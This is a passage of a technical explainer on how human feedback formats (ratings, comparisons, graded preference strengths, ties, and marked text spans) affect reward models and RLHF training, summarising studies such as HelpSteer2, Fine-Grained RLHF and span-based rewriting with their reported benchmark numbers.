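A reward model trained on comparisons that record only the winner scored 91.5, against 93.0 for one trained on ratings. Ratings had an advantage, though, because they also show how far apart two answers are. When the scaled loss added preference strength to the comparisons, the score rose to 92.7, nearly matching the ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded. The margin loss used the same preference strengths but brought no overall gain, so how the loss uses them also matters.

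The best result came from using both kinds of data. The researchers trained a reward model on helpfulness ratings first, then on comparisons with the scaled loss, which raised the score from 93.0 to 93.7. To check whether a second round of training alone explained the gain, they converted the ratings into pairs and used those in the second round instead. The score was 92.9, no better than before. This suggests that the comparisons contained information the ratings lacked, consistent with the 45.5% figure. Reversing the order, with comparisons first and ratings second, gave only 92.2.

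### More detail, lower scores

Preference strength helped, but two other kinds of detail in the dataset did not. A reward model trained on all five qualities scored 92.4 on RewardBench, against 93.0 for one trained on helpfulness alone. A reward model must produce a single score, so the researchers combined the five predictions in a weighted sum. They chose the weights that worked best on RewardBench, which gave the five-quality model an advantage over the helpfulness model.

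The annotators' explanations suggest why the extra ratings added so little. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify what each explanation discussed. About 78% mentioned helpfulness and 61% correctness, but only 24% mentioned verbosity and 8% complexity. People don't want an answer to be as long or as complex as possible, so ratings of verbosity and complexity describe an answer without showing whether it is good. Still, the model with all five ratings scored higher on the hard chat tasks (85.5 against 84.2), so the separate ratings may help when two answers are close in quality.

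Training on the written explanations, which averaged about 100 words, also gave disappointing results. The researchers trained one model to read two answers, write an explanation of this kind and then name the winner, and another to name only the winner. The first scored 88.1 and the second 90.0, both below the ordinary reward models, which score each answer separately.

On hard chat, however, the model that wrote explanations scored higher than the one that only named the winner, at 82.2 against 80.0. It scored lower on safety and reasoning, which were not the focus of the training data. Using up to three explanations per pair instead of one also raised the overall score from 86.1 to 88.1. Wang and colleagues caution that they had fewer than 7,000 pairs and that annotators wrote in whatever form they liked, so a larger or more structured set of explanations might give a different result.

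### How reliable the differences are

Most of these differences are small. With 2,985 tasks and an accuracy near 93%, each score has a standard error of about half a point. The researchers also tried three learning rates for each model, tested several saved versions and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. This raises all the scores somewhat and makes a gap of a few tenths hard to interpret. After they removed 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with prompts in the benchmark, the best score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. The 1.2-point gap between the regular and scaled losses is more convincing than the 0.3-point gap between the best rating-based and comparison-based models.

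RewardBench has also saturated since then. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on NVIDIA's next dataset, reports that the top models exceed 95% and that the benchmark contains shortcuts. In its math tasks, for example, the correct answers use a different layout from the wrong ones. GPT-4 also decided which answer was correct in some hard chat tasks, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's judgments. A successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), is much harder. Across 17 reward models, scores on the old and new versions had a correlation of 0.97, so the original could still separate strong models from weak ones, but that doesn't make it precise enough to separate two good ones.

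Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained policies with DPO on the comparisons and, separately, on pairs derived from the ratings. The policies trained on comparisons scored higher, with 52.8% against 47.7% on Arena-Hard and 40.4% against 32.6% on AlpacaEval 2. These gaps favor asking people to compare responses. The equivalent test on reward models also favored comparisons, but by only 0.8 points (93.7 against 92.9 on RewardBench).

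Preference strength made almost no difference to these policies. The DPO versions of the regular, margin and scaled losses scored 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9% on Arena-Hard, with a margin of error of about three points. All three scored below the starting model's 55.7% on that test but improved on its AlpacaEval 2 score. The training algorithm had a much larger effect. With the researchers' best reward model, PPO reached 58.6% on Arena-Hard, and REINFORCE, an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 85.0%.

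### When ratings and comparisons conflict

NVIDIA's annotators gave ratings and comparisons that mostly matched. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found far less agreement. They took 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and recruited 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half the workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and the other half compared pairs and could declare a tie. Four workers judged each item. The researchers then converted the ratings to comparisons, so an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4.

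| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Ratings and comparisons agree | 40.6% |
| One gives a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| They give opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two methods agreed on about 40% of pairs. In most of the disagreements, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. When both produced a winner, it was the same answer about two-thirds of the time. Overall agreement is still weak. The methods would have agreed on 33% of pairs by chance, given how often each produced each result, so kappa is only 0.11.

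However, different people did the two tasks, so the format is not the only possible cause. Even among workers who made comparisons, one worker agreed with the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting a tie declared by only one side as half an agreement. Ordinary disagreement between people must therefore explain a good part of the 60%. The answers were also hard to separate because one model wrote them all. When both methods named a winner, the ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points if the methods agreed and 1.28 if they disagreed.

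Bansal and colleagues also found that a reward model can have an advantage when the evaluation uses the same feedback format as its training data. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, with both kinds of feedback coming from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those from a stronger model, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% to 45.1% with the comparison-based reward model and to 39.2% with the rating-based one. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points with the comparison-based model and 5.0 with the rating-based one. A study that evaluates its models only with comparisons may therefore overstate the value of training on comparisons.

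To isolate the effect of format, the same people must both rate and compare the same items. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had fifteen experts do this with 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts and 50 paintings per category. The experts considered five aspects, such as brush technique and composition. They rated every painting from 1 to 5 on each aspect and also compared pairs of paintings, with ties allowed.

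The researchers used each expert's judgments to rank the 50 paintings and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons gave higher agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and aspect, and the advantage tended to be larger for subjective aspects such as artistic conception. These results fit Thurstone's reason for avoiding numbers.

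The comparisons required much more work, with 45,900 judgments against 3,750 ratings. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgments was equal. But chatbot answers, unlike paintings, can be factually wrong, and agreement between experts doesn't prove that the experts are right.

Zhao and colleagues still needed the ratings, because an order alone doesn't show how good the paintings are. They used the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points on the scale. A developer of language models faces the same problem when choosing which answers are good enough to train on. NVIDIA's rating-based reward model gives scores from about 0 to 4, each with a stated meaning, so the developer can set a minimum. NVIDIA's best comparison-based model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and these have no stated meaning.

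### Treating a graded label as a probability

The scaled loss weights each comparison by its preference strength, using values of 1, 2 and 3 that don't come from a theory of how people judge. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead interpret a graded label as an estimate of how many people would prefer the answer. They point out that developers often discard this information. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators chose among four strengths, but Meta treated the top two as the same and left out comparisons with weaker preferences.

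In their framework, each label is a number z between 0 and 1. "A is better" becomes 1, "B is better" becomes 0, and a tie becomes 0.5. "A is slightly better" might become 0.75, meaning that 75% of people would prefer A. The loss is then

loss = −z log P − (1 − z) log(1 − P)

where P is the reward model's probability that a person prefers A. If z is 1 or 0, this is the regular loss. If z is 0.5, the loss is lowest when the scores are equal, so ties teach the model something instead of being thrown away, as they were for InstructGPT. If z is 0.75, the loss is lowest when A is ahead by 1.1.

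This works only if, for any pair, the average label across all possible annotators equals the share of people who prefer A, whichever scale the annotators use. Liu, Pan and colleagues call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd, after a 1907 article by Francis Galton about a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses varied widely, but their average was within a pound of the true weight. Similarly, a single annotator's label can be far from the population's view as long as the errors cancel out across annotators.

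If the assumption holds, graded labels contain less noise. Suppose 70% of people prefer A. A yes-or-no label is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.7 and its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If annotators can also declare ties, they might choose 1, 0.5 and 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The mean is still 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, but the average of the squared labels is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the variance is 0.6 − 0.49 = 0.11. It would take almost twice as many yes-or-no labels to estimate the 70% share equally well.

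Graded and yes-or-no labels have the same average, so they lead to the same reward model if the data are unlimited. Graded labels help when data are limited, because a noisy label can then pull the model in the wrong direction. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that graded labels give a Rademacher complexity no higher than yes-or-no labels do. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a tighter limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data.

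### Experiments on levels and ties

To test this, Liu, Pan and colleagues needed pairs for which they knew the true share of people who prefer each answer. No such dataset exists, so they simulated one. They took a public collection of about 80,000 pairs, scored the answers with a strong reward model and treated its probabilities as the true shares. They generated labels on different scales and trained two small models on them, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. The table shows the average accuracy on RewardBench over five runs.

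| Labels | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels (yes or no) | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Allowing a third level gave most of the benefit. Five levels added almost a point for Llama and nothing for Gemma. On held-out pairs from the original collection, accuracy hardly changed with the number of levels, ranging from 93.3% to 93.8% for Llama and from 93.7% to 94.0% for Gemma.

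These conditions favor graded labels. The simulated annotators satisfied the assumption exactly, and they always chose one of the two levels nearest to the true share. With a share of 0.7 and three levels, they would choose 1 with a probability of 0.4 and 0.5 with a probability of 0.6. The variance is 0.06, about half that in the example above. The reward model that supplied the probabilities ranked first on RewardBench at the time. Finer labels carried more information from this model, so some of the gain on that benchmark may come from imitating it.

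A second experiment varied the share of ties. The total stayed at 32,768 pairs, so each added tie replaced a pair with a clear winner.

| Share of ties | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% |

Training only on ties fails, because a reward model can satisfy every label by giving all answers the same score. As the share of ties varies from 0% to 75%, RewardBench results go up and down without a clear pattern. Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that a certain proportion of ties improves learning. On held-out pairs from the original collection, including ties did improve results, by at most one or two points. The RewardBench results support a weaker claim, that ties can replace many of the decided pairs with little loss of accuracy. That is still a reason to keep ties a developer has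 already paid for, since dropping them shrinks the dataset without any benefit.

Training on ties also made the reward models less overconfident. With no ties in training, Llama's loss on the true probabilities was 1.04, worse than the 0.69 it would get by predicting 50% for every pair. With 25% ties, the loss fell to 0.33.

### Do annotators use the levels in the same way?

The assumption is easy to satisfy for yes-or-no labels. If annotators are a random sample of users and report their own preferences, the share who choose A equals, on average, the share of users who prefer A. For graded labels, the number attached to each level must also be right.

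Suppose 95% of people prefer a bulleted list to a paragraph, but everyone finds the difference slight. Every annotator rates their preferred format "slightly better", so 95% of the labels are 0.75 and 5% are 0.25. The average label is 0.725 instead of 0.95, and the gap in scores settles at 1.0 instead of 2.9. How strongly people prefer the list is a different quantity from how many prefer it, as in the earlier case of an action that wins most comparisons but is worth less. A developer who wants to know how much people care might prefer the smaller gap, but it underestimates the share of people who prefer the list.

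Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest changing the guidelines to tell annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that answer. This gives the label a definite meaning, but annotators would have to predict what others want instead of reporting their own view. NVIDIA's guidelines define the levels by the type of flaw, which is easier to check but doesn't correspond to a fixed percentage.

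Groups of annotators seem to use the levels differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators of general, science and coding prompts most often marked one answer as "better", while judgments of multilingual prompts clustered around no difference. Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that a different company managed the multilingual annotators and that one company may have trained people to give stronger judgments. Easier prompts are another possible explanation. The choice of company can't fully explain the difference, because the company whose annotators gave stronger judgments also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose judgments clustered around no difference.

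A reward model can learn where the preference levels lie instead of using a fixed number for each. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places thresholds along the gap between the scores of responses A and B. Suppose the thresholds are at 0.5, 2 and 4, with matching ones below zero. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 means a tie, 0.5 to 2 means "slightly better", 2 to 4 means "better", and anything above 4 means "much better". People are inconsistent, so the model gives each label a probability. If A scores 1 higher than B, the probabilities are 35% for "A is slightly better", 22% for "A is better", 5% for "A is much better", 20% for a tie and 18% for any preference for B. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible.

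They tested this method on human labels from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which makes six combinations of model and dataset. They evaluated each combination on RewardBench and the harder RM-Bench, for 12 tests in total. The table shows each method's average across the six combinations on each benchmark, and how many of the 12 tests it came first in.

| Method | RM-Bench | RewardBench | Times first |
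|---|---|---|---|
| Margin loss | 62.8 | 75.4 | 1 |
| Scaled loss | 62.0 | 76.8 | 2 |
| Fixed probabilities | 59.9 | 73.8 | 1 |
| Learned thresholds | 63.8 | 78.5 | 7 |

Another version of the thresholds came first in the remaining test. Learned thresholds have the best averages, but the order of the methods changes from one model and dataset to the next, and each result comes from a single training run. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in only seven of the 12 tests, so its clear lead in NVIDIA's experiment does not hold in general. Fixed probabilities, which follow the same idea as the labels of Liu, Pan and colleagues, had the lowest averages of the four. The benefit that appeared with simulated annotators therefore seems to depend on choosing the right numbers for real ones. (These tests compare ways of using graded labels. They don't show that graded labels are worse than yes-or-no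 labels.)

Afsharrad and colleagues also shifted the labels by one level to imitate annotators who are systematically too harsh or too generous. Accuracy barely changed even when they shifted every label, because the thresholds moved to compensate. But the method uses one set of thresholds for all annotators, so it can't correct for differences between them, such as when one person says "better" and another says "slightly better" for the same strength of preference.

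Correcting for differences between annotators requires a record of who made each judgment. In their statistical survey, Liu and colleagues describe a common approach that gives each annotator a parameter for how closely their choices follow the underlying scores. Erratic annotators get low values, so their choices count as weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues note that using one value per person for all topics is crude, since someone may judge code reliably and poetry almost at random.

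All of these methods assume that annotators have a preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some judgments express a stable preference, others express a weak one that depends on how the question is worded, and some have no preference behind them. NVIDIA's annotators had to choose a winner even when they saw no difference, and the resulting "slightly better" label looks the same in the data as a small but real preference.

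## Marking the faulty part of an answer: two experiments with text spans

Preference strength doesn't show which part of an answer made the difference. In the Berlin Wall example, the reward model must still infer from a label of "much better" for A that B's wrong year was the problem, although the annotator could have highlighted the year. Ordinary prose, unlike a mathematical solution, doesn't divide naturally into steps that people can judge one by one, so annotators mark spans of whatever length they choose. Two experiments tested whether these marks make better training data than comparisons. One used them to train reward models that score an answer piece by piece, and the other had a language model rewrite the marked parts.

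### How annotators marked errors in QA-Feedback

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a training method, Fine-Grained RLHF, and a dataset, QA-Feedback. The dataset's questions are ambiguous. For example, "Who was prime minister of Canada in 1920?" has two answers because two people held the office that year. Each question comes with Wikipedia passages, and a good answer uses them to cover every reasonable reading.

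The researchers fine-tuned T5-large, a small language model, on 1,000 human-written answers and then sampled its answers to about 3,350 other questions. Fifteen Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, chosen with a qualification test, marked three types of error in these answers. Two workers marked the same 300 answers, which gives a measure of agreement.

| Error type | Unit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence | 83% |
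| False or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

Annotators could start and end a span anywhere, but two annotators rarely chose exactly the same boundaries. The researchers therefore converted the marks to larger units. A part of a sentence, meaning the text between commas or semicolons, counts as faulty if a marked span overlaps it. Annotators checked facts only in text they had not already marked as irrelevant or repetitive. They also corrected each answer.

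To test the marks against ordinary preference data, the researchers had the same annotators compare four answers per question, which makes six pairs, with ties allowed. Marking and correcting one answer took about six minutes and cost $1.65, as did judging all six pairs. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

### Three reward models and one formula

Each type of error has its own reward model. The relevance model gives −1 to each part of a sentence in which it detects irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, and +1 to every other part. The factuality model scores whole sentences in the same way for factual errors, and its input also includes the Wikipedia passages. The completeness model gives the entire answer one score, like an ordinary reward model.

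Fine-Grained RLHF combines them into a reward for each token t:

reward at t = Σₖ wₖ Rₖ(segment ending at t) − β log(π(t) / π₀(t))

The sum runs over the three reward models, each of which contributes only when one of its segments ends at t. The weight wₖ is 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Suppose someone asks when the Berlin Wall fell, and the policy answers: "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1991. East Germany had built it in 1961, and Berlin now has many museums. Crowds climbed onto the wall that night." The year is wrong and the museums are irrelevant. If the reward models detect both faults and the completeness score is 0.2, the rewards without the drift penalty are:

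| Text just written | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Berlin Wall fell in November 1991. | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.2 |
| East Germany had built it in 1961, | +0.3 | | | +0.3 |
| and Berlin now has many museums. | −0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.2 |
| Crowds climbed onto the wall that night. | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.06 | +0.86 |

The answer scores 1.16 in total. Correcting the year would add 1.0, all of it at the end of the first sentence. An ordinary reward model would give one score after the last word, so training would need many more answers to connect a low score with the wrong year.

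### The effect of timing alone

Wu and colleagues tested whether it helps to deliver the same reward in pieces. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue provocative prompts without toxic language. An existing detector called Perspective scored the toxicity of the text from 0 to 1. In one version, the model received a single reward of 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. In the other, it received a reward for each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that sentence caused.

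If a first sentence raises toxicity from 0 to 0.1 and a second raises it to 0.6, the sentence rewards are −0.1 and −0.5. They add up to −0.6, while the single reward for the same text is 0.4. For any given prompt, the sum and the single reward differ by a constant, so both methods rank texts the same way and differ only in when the model receives the reward.

The version with sentence rewards learned faster and ended with a toxicity of 0.081, against 0.130 for the single reward and 0.192 before training. Its text was also more fluent. However, the researchers tuned the versions separately and chose a weaker drift penalty for the sentence rewards, so the timing of the rewards may not explain the whole difference. The experiment also used no human marks, so it shows that location helps when an automatic detector supplies it for free and always applies the same standard.

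### Fewer errors, but no clear overall preference

On question answering, the reward models predicted the human marks only moderately well. The relevance model classified 69.6% of sentence parts correctly, and the factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. Judging by the balance of the training data, a model that always predicted "no error" would have been right about 52% of the time on relevance and 68% on factuality.

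The completeness model picked the more complete answer in 70.9% of pairs, while a reward model trained on overall comparisons picked the preferred answer in 57.2%. Wu and colleagues see this as confirmation that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective than a single type of error. But the tests also differed, because people judged the overall comparisons, while a program created the completeness pairs by comparing the passage sentences each answer drew on with those behind the annotators' corrected answer. A program applies its rule consistently, so its choices are easier to predict than people's.

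The 57.2% also means that Fine-Grained RLHF was compared with a weak baseline. By comparison, OpenAI's reward models for InstructGPT predicted the choices of new annotators 69.6% of the time.

The researchers then trained policies and scored their test answers with the three error-specific reward models. The first two columns give the shares of sentence parts and of sentences with no detected error.

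| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 1,000 human answers | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
| Imitation of all 3,853 human answers | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.044 |
| RLHF with overall comparisons | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |

These scores give Fine-Grained RLHF an advantage, because its policy trained against the same reward models. But human annotators found a similar pattern in 200 test examples. They marked fewer irrelevant passages and fewer factual errors in the answers from Fine-Grained RLHF than in those from RLHF with comparisons. They also judged the Fine-Grained RLHF answers more complete in 39 cases (19.5%) and less complete in 19 (9.5%), with ties in the rest. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

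The overall verdict was much closer. Annotators preferred the answer from Fine-Grained RLHF in 30.5% of cases and the answer from RLHF with comparisons in 24.5%, and they called 45% ties. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as these 61 wins against 49, from 200 examples, about 29% of the time. People found fewer errors of each type in Fine-Grained RLHF's answers but did not clearly prefer them. The remaining differences may have been too small to matter, or the annotators may have cared about something outside the three error types. RLHF with comparisons did no better even though it trains directly for this kind of overall verdict, which counts in favor of the marks.

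### How the reward models compete

The formula doesn't always discourage padding. A true but irrelevant sentence with no commas earns 0.5 for factuality and loses 0.3 for relevance, so it adds 0.2 to the total. Only the relevance model works against such sentences, and taking it away changes the answers dramatically. Wu and colleagues removed each reward model in turn and measured the results on their development questions:

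| Reward models in training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

One of the questions was how much it cost to raise the Costa Concordia, a cruise ship that capsized off Italy in 2012. The passages give a cost of about $2 billion for the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping, but no figure for raising the ship. With all three reward models, the policy gave the $2 billion figure and explained what it covered. Without the relevance model, it recounted the salvage operation in detail and stated the cost twice. Without the factuality model, it answered in one sentence that raising the ship had cost $2 billion, which is false. Without the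 completeness model, it left out the account of the disaster.

Smaller changes in the weights have milder effects in the same directions. When the researchers raised the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4, the average length of test answers fell from 110 to 75. The relevance score rose from 0.425 to 0.637, while the factuality score fell from 0.860 to 0.760. Wu and colleagues suggest that factuality fell because the stronger penalty for irrelevance discourages the policy from copying from the passages, and copied material is usually accurate.

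Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same conflict in *From Refuse to Richness*. They trained models on long answers with one reward for avoiding unsupported claims and another for covering a list of key points. The models said less when support was strictly rewarded, and made more unsupported claims when only coverage was rewarded.

With separate reward models, developers can therefore control this balance, but they also have to choose it. In an ordinary comparison, the annotator decides whether a longer answer is worth an extra error, whereas in Fine-Grained RLHF developers decide this by weighting the rewards. Wu and colleagues set the weights by trying combinations until all three rewards rose during training.

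### Rewriting the parts that annotators disliked

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, used marked spans without training a reward model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a document, such as a news article or a restaurant review, and a demanding question about it, then sampled two answers. Four annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in both answers and ticked their reasons on a list that included wordiness and factual errors. They then chose the better answer.

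The dataset covers 277 answers, with 1,303 disliked spans and only 145 liked ones. Many of the spans are long. Annotators highlighted about 115,000 words in total, an average of almost 80 per span.

Llama then rewrote its own answers from left to right, fixing one disliked span at each step. If an annotator had marked the year and the museums in the Berlin Wall answer, the first step would correct the year and the second would remove the museums. Each new version became the preferred answer in a pair with the version before it. The first pair would differ in little besides the year, so little else could explain the preference when a model is trained on it. Llama could edit beyond the marked span where the surrounding text no longer fit, and a program rejected sequences that changed too much at once.

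Annotators can't reliably choose between near-identical answers. With this method they don't have to, because it starts from a complaint about the text and treats the revised version as better. No one checks that it is, and CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a half-revised answer may be worse than the original if its parts no longer match in style or purpose.

Near-identical answers also cause trouble for DPO, because its loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. In the earlier example, training doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. The loss would be the same if training halved the probability of the preferred answer and cut the other to an eighth. In that case both answers become less likely, and other text, which may be much worse, becomes more likely. CH-Wang and colleagues report that training with DPO on the step-by-step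 pairs could make the model break down completely.

They therefore tried several losses and kept the one that worked best for each kind of data. For all the edited pairs, this was the loss from *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which also controls whether each answer's probability rises or falls. For plain comparisons, DPO worked best.

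### The time cost of marking spans

Annotators took an average of 455 seconds to mark two answers, tick their reasons and choose a winner, compared with 419 seconds to choose a winner alone. The full procedure took only 36 seconds (9%) longer, although it produced about ten spans and forty ticked reasons. The extra time is less than four seconds per span, which is hardly enough to highlight the text and read the list of reasons.

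Annotators must have saved time elsewhere. CH-Wang and colleagues explain that comparing two long answers already requires people to read closely and work out what is wrong with each. Marking the faults records this work and may make the final choice quicker.

Each session yields one ordinary comparison plus an average of 4.7 edited pairs per answer, or 10.4 pairs in total. By that count, each pair takes 44 seconds instead of 419. But CH-Wang and colleagues caution against simply counting pairs, and pairs from the same answer share much of their text.

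These times are for annotators who already had to compare two answers. The experiment doesn't show how long it would take to mark a single answer, or whether annotators would read it as carefully without a second answer to compare.

### Results of training on the rewrites

CH-Wang and colleagues trained Llama on different kinds of pairs, then had people compare the models' answers to 40 new prompts and a GPT-4-based judge compare answers to 138 prompts. The researchers converted the results to Elo scores. The third column gives the 95% interval for how far each model was behind the best one according to the human judges. Negative numbers mean the model may have been ahead.

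| Training data | Elo, human judges | Points behind the best | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 1383 | 71 to 305 | 1355 |
| Imitation of the final rewrites | 1377 | 70 to 310 | 1353 |
| Plain comparisons | 1465 | 4 to 247 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 1525 | −52 to 183 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 1612 | −52 to 155 | 1617 |
| Individual steps, 277 pairs | 1620 | −105 to 120 | 1602 |
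| Individual steps, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | | 1629 |

The best model was 169 points ahead of the one trained on plain comparisons, so people would prefer its answer about 73% of the time. The interval is 4 to 247 points, or 51% to 81%. It is wide because people made only 263 comparisons among seven models, about a dozen per pair. With GPT-4 as the judge, 2,898 comparisons gave a lead of 253 points, with an interval of 207 to 291. The advantage is therefore probably real, but how strongly people prefer the best model is very uncertain.

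The intermediate steps made little difference. A model trained only on pairs of the original answer and the final rewrite scored 1612, 22 points below the best model. The difference was not statistically significant. A developer could have the model fix all the marked spans in a single rewrite and get most of the benefit.

CH-Wang and colleagues also suggest that marking even one span per answer could work well, because training on a random sample of 277 steps worked almost as well as training on all 1,303. But the sample came from answers in which annotators had marked as many spans as they wanted. The model trained on only the first edit of each answer is a closer test of marking one span, and it scored 95 points lower than the model trained on the random sample. Even that model had first learned to imitate the final rewrites, which depend on all the marks.

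### What caused the gain?

Unlike training on edited pairs, training on plain comparisons lacked the marks, left out the step of imitating the final rewrites, and used a different loss. Imitation alone didn't improve Llama (1377 against 1383), so the missing step is unlikely to explain the gap by itself, but imitation may have helped in combination with the edited pairs.

A larger gap in the evidence is that the experiments never test rewriting without human marking. In every condition with edited pairs, a person found the faults and Llama fixed them. If having Llama find the faults in its own answers worked equally well, the human marks would have added nothing. CH-Wang and colleagues note that they haven't tried this.

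D'Oosterlinck and colleagues provide evidence that rewriting can work without human marks. They asked GPT-4-turbo to revise answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to make them clearer, more correct and more engaging. They compared the resulting pairs of original and revised answers with three other datasets of the same size (32,000 prompts). In one, GPT-4-turbo chose the better of two Llama answers. In another, it wrote a new answer, which counted as better than Llama's.

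Training on the revised answers gave the best results. GPT-4-turbo also wrote the preferred answers in the dataset of new answers, so a stronger author doesn't explain the advantage. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute it mainly to the contrast between the two answers, because a revision changes what needs improving and leaves much of the rest unchanged.

Rewriting could therefore account for much of the gain that CH-Wang and colleagues found. But GPT-4-turbo revised a weaker model's answers, whereas their Llama model revised its own. A model that made a mistake because it lacked the relevant knowledge may need someone else to point it out.

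*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) tested how well models available that year could find the faults that people would mark in AI-written literary paragraphs. Three professional writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, and the overlap between the spans they chose was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. The best models' overlap with the writers was 0.46, not much less than the writers' overlap with each other. To find out whether models' marks work as well as people's for training, researchers would have to have Llama rewrite each answer twice, once from a person's marks and once from its own, and then train a model on each set.

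### Why annotators agree on sentences but not on spans

The two experiments seem to give conflicting results on how consistent detailed feedback is. Wu and colleagues report that their annotators agreed more on each type of error than on comparisons, although they give no figure for the comparisons. CH-Wang and colleagues found moderate agreement on comparisons, with a kappa of 0.47, and almost none on exact spans and the reasons for them.

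Much of the difference in agreement comes from the unit being compared. If one annotator marks "1991" and another marks "fell in November 1991", they have chosen different spans but agree that the sentence contains a false fact. The annotators of QA-Feedback also rarely agreed on exact boundaries, and their agreement rates of 83% to 92% are for sentence parts, sentences and whole answers. About half of the sentence parts and three-quarters of the answers were faulty, so agreement corrected for chance (kappa) is still fairly high, at about 0.66 for relevance and 0.60 for completeness.

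Agreement between annotators also depends on their instructions. Wu and colleagues asked annotators to mark every error, defined each type, and supplied the passages and a human-written answer for reference. CH-Wang and colleagues asked what people liked and disliked, offered 39 possible reasons, and didn't specify how many spans to mark. An annotator who leaves a sentence unmarked may still agree with one who marks it. CH-Wang and colleagues therefore treat variation in the marked spans as information about the breadth of people's preferences.

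Even experts who mark the same span may give different reasons for it. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, the overlap between writers fell from 0.57 to 0.23 when the category of the fault also had to match. One writer classified a phrase about numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle" as a cliché and another as unnecessary exposition, both of which are reasonable descriptions.

The two methods treat unmarked text differently. Fine-Grained RLHF trains its reward models to treat unmarked text as free of errors, so each fault that an annotator overlooks becomes a wrong label. The rewriting method learns only from marked spans. An overlooked fault stays in both versions of the answer, so the pair provides no training signal about it.

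### Span feedback from AI

Wu and colleagues ended by asking whether a language model could mark the spans. In *Text2Grad*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this with GPT-4o, which wrote a critique of each answer and then listed the answer's good and poor spans. They trained a reward model to imitate this feedback. During reinforcement learning, tokens in good spans receive a reward of +1, tokens in poor spans −1 and all others 0.

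They compared several kinds of feedback on summaries of Reddit posts. The scores are for ROUGE-L, a version of the word-overlap measure described earlier.

| Feedback | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| One score per summary | 0.262 |
| A label on individual tokens | 0.196 |
| Human feedback, converted to spans | 0.286 |
| Spans from GPT-4o | 0.275 |
| Spans from GPT-4o after written reasoning | 0.291 |

Human and AI feedback led to nearly the same ROUGE scores, and the AI feedback cost less than a fifth of a cent per summary. But ROUGE is a poor measure of what people prefer, so this is weak evidence that the two kinds of feedback are interchangeable.

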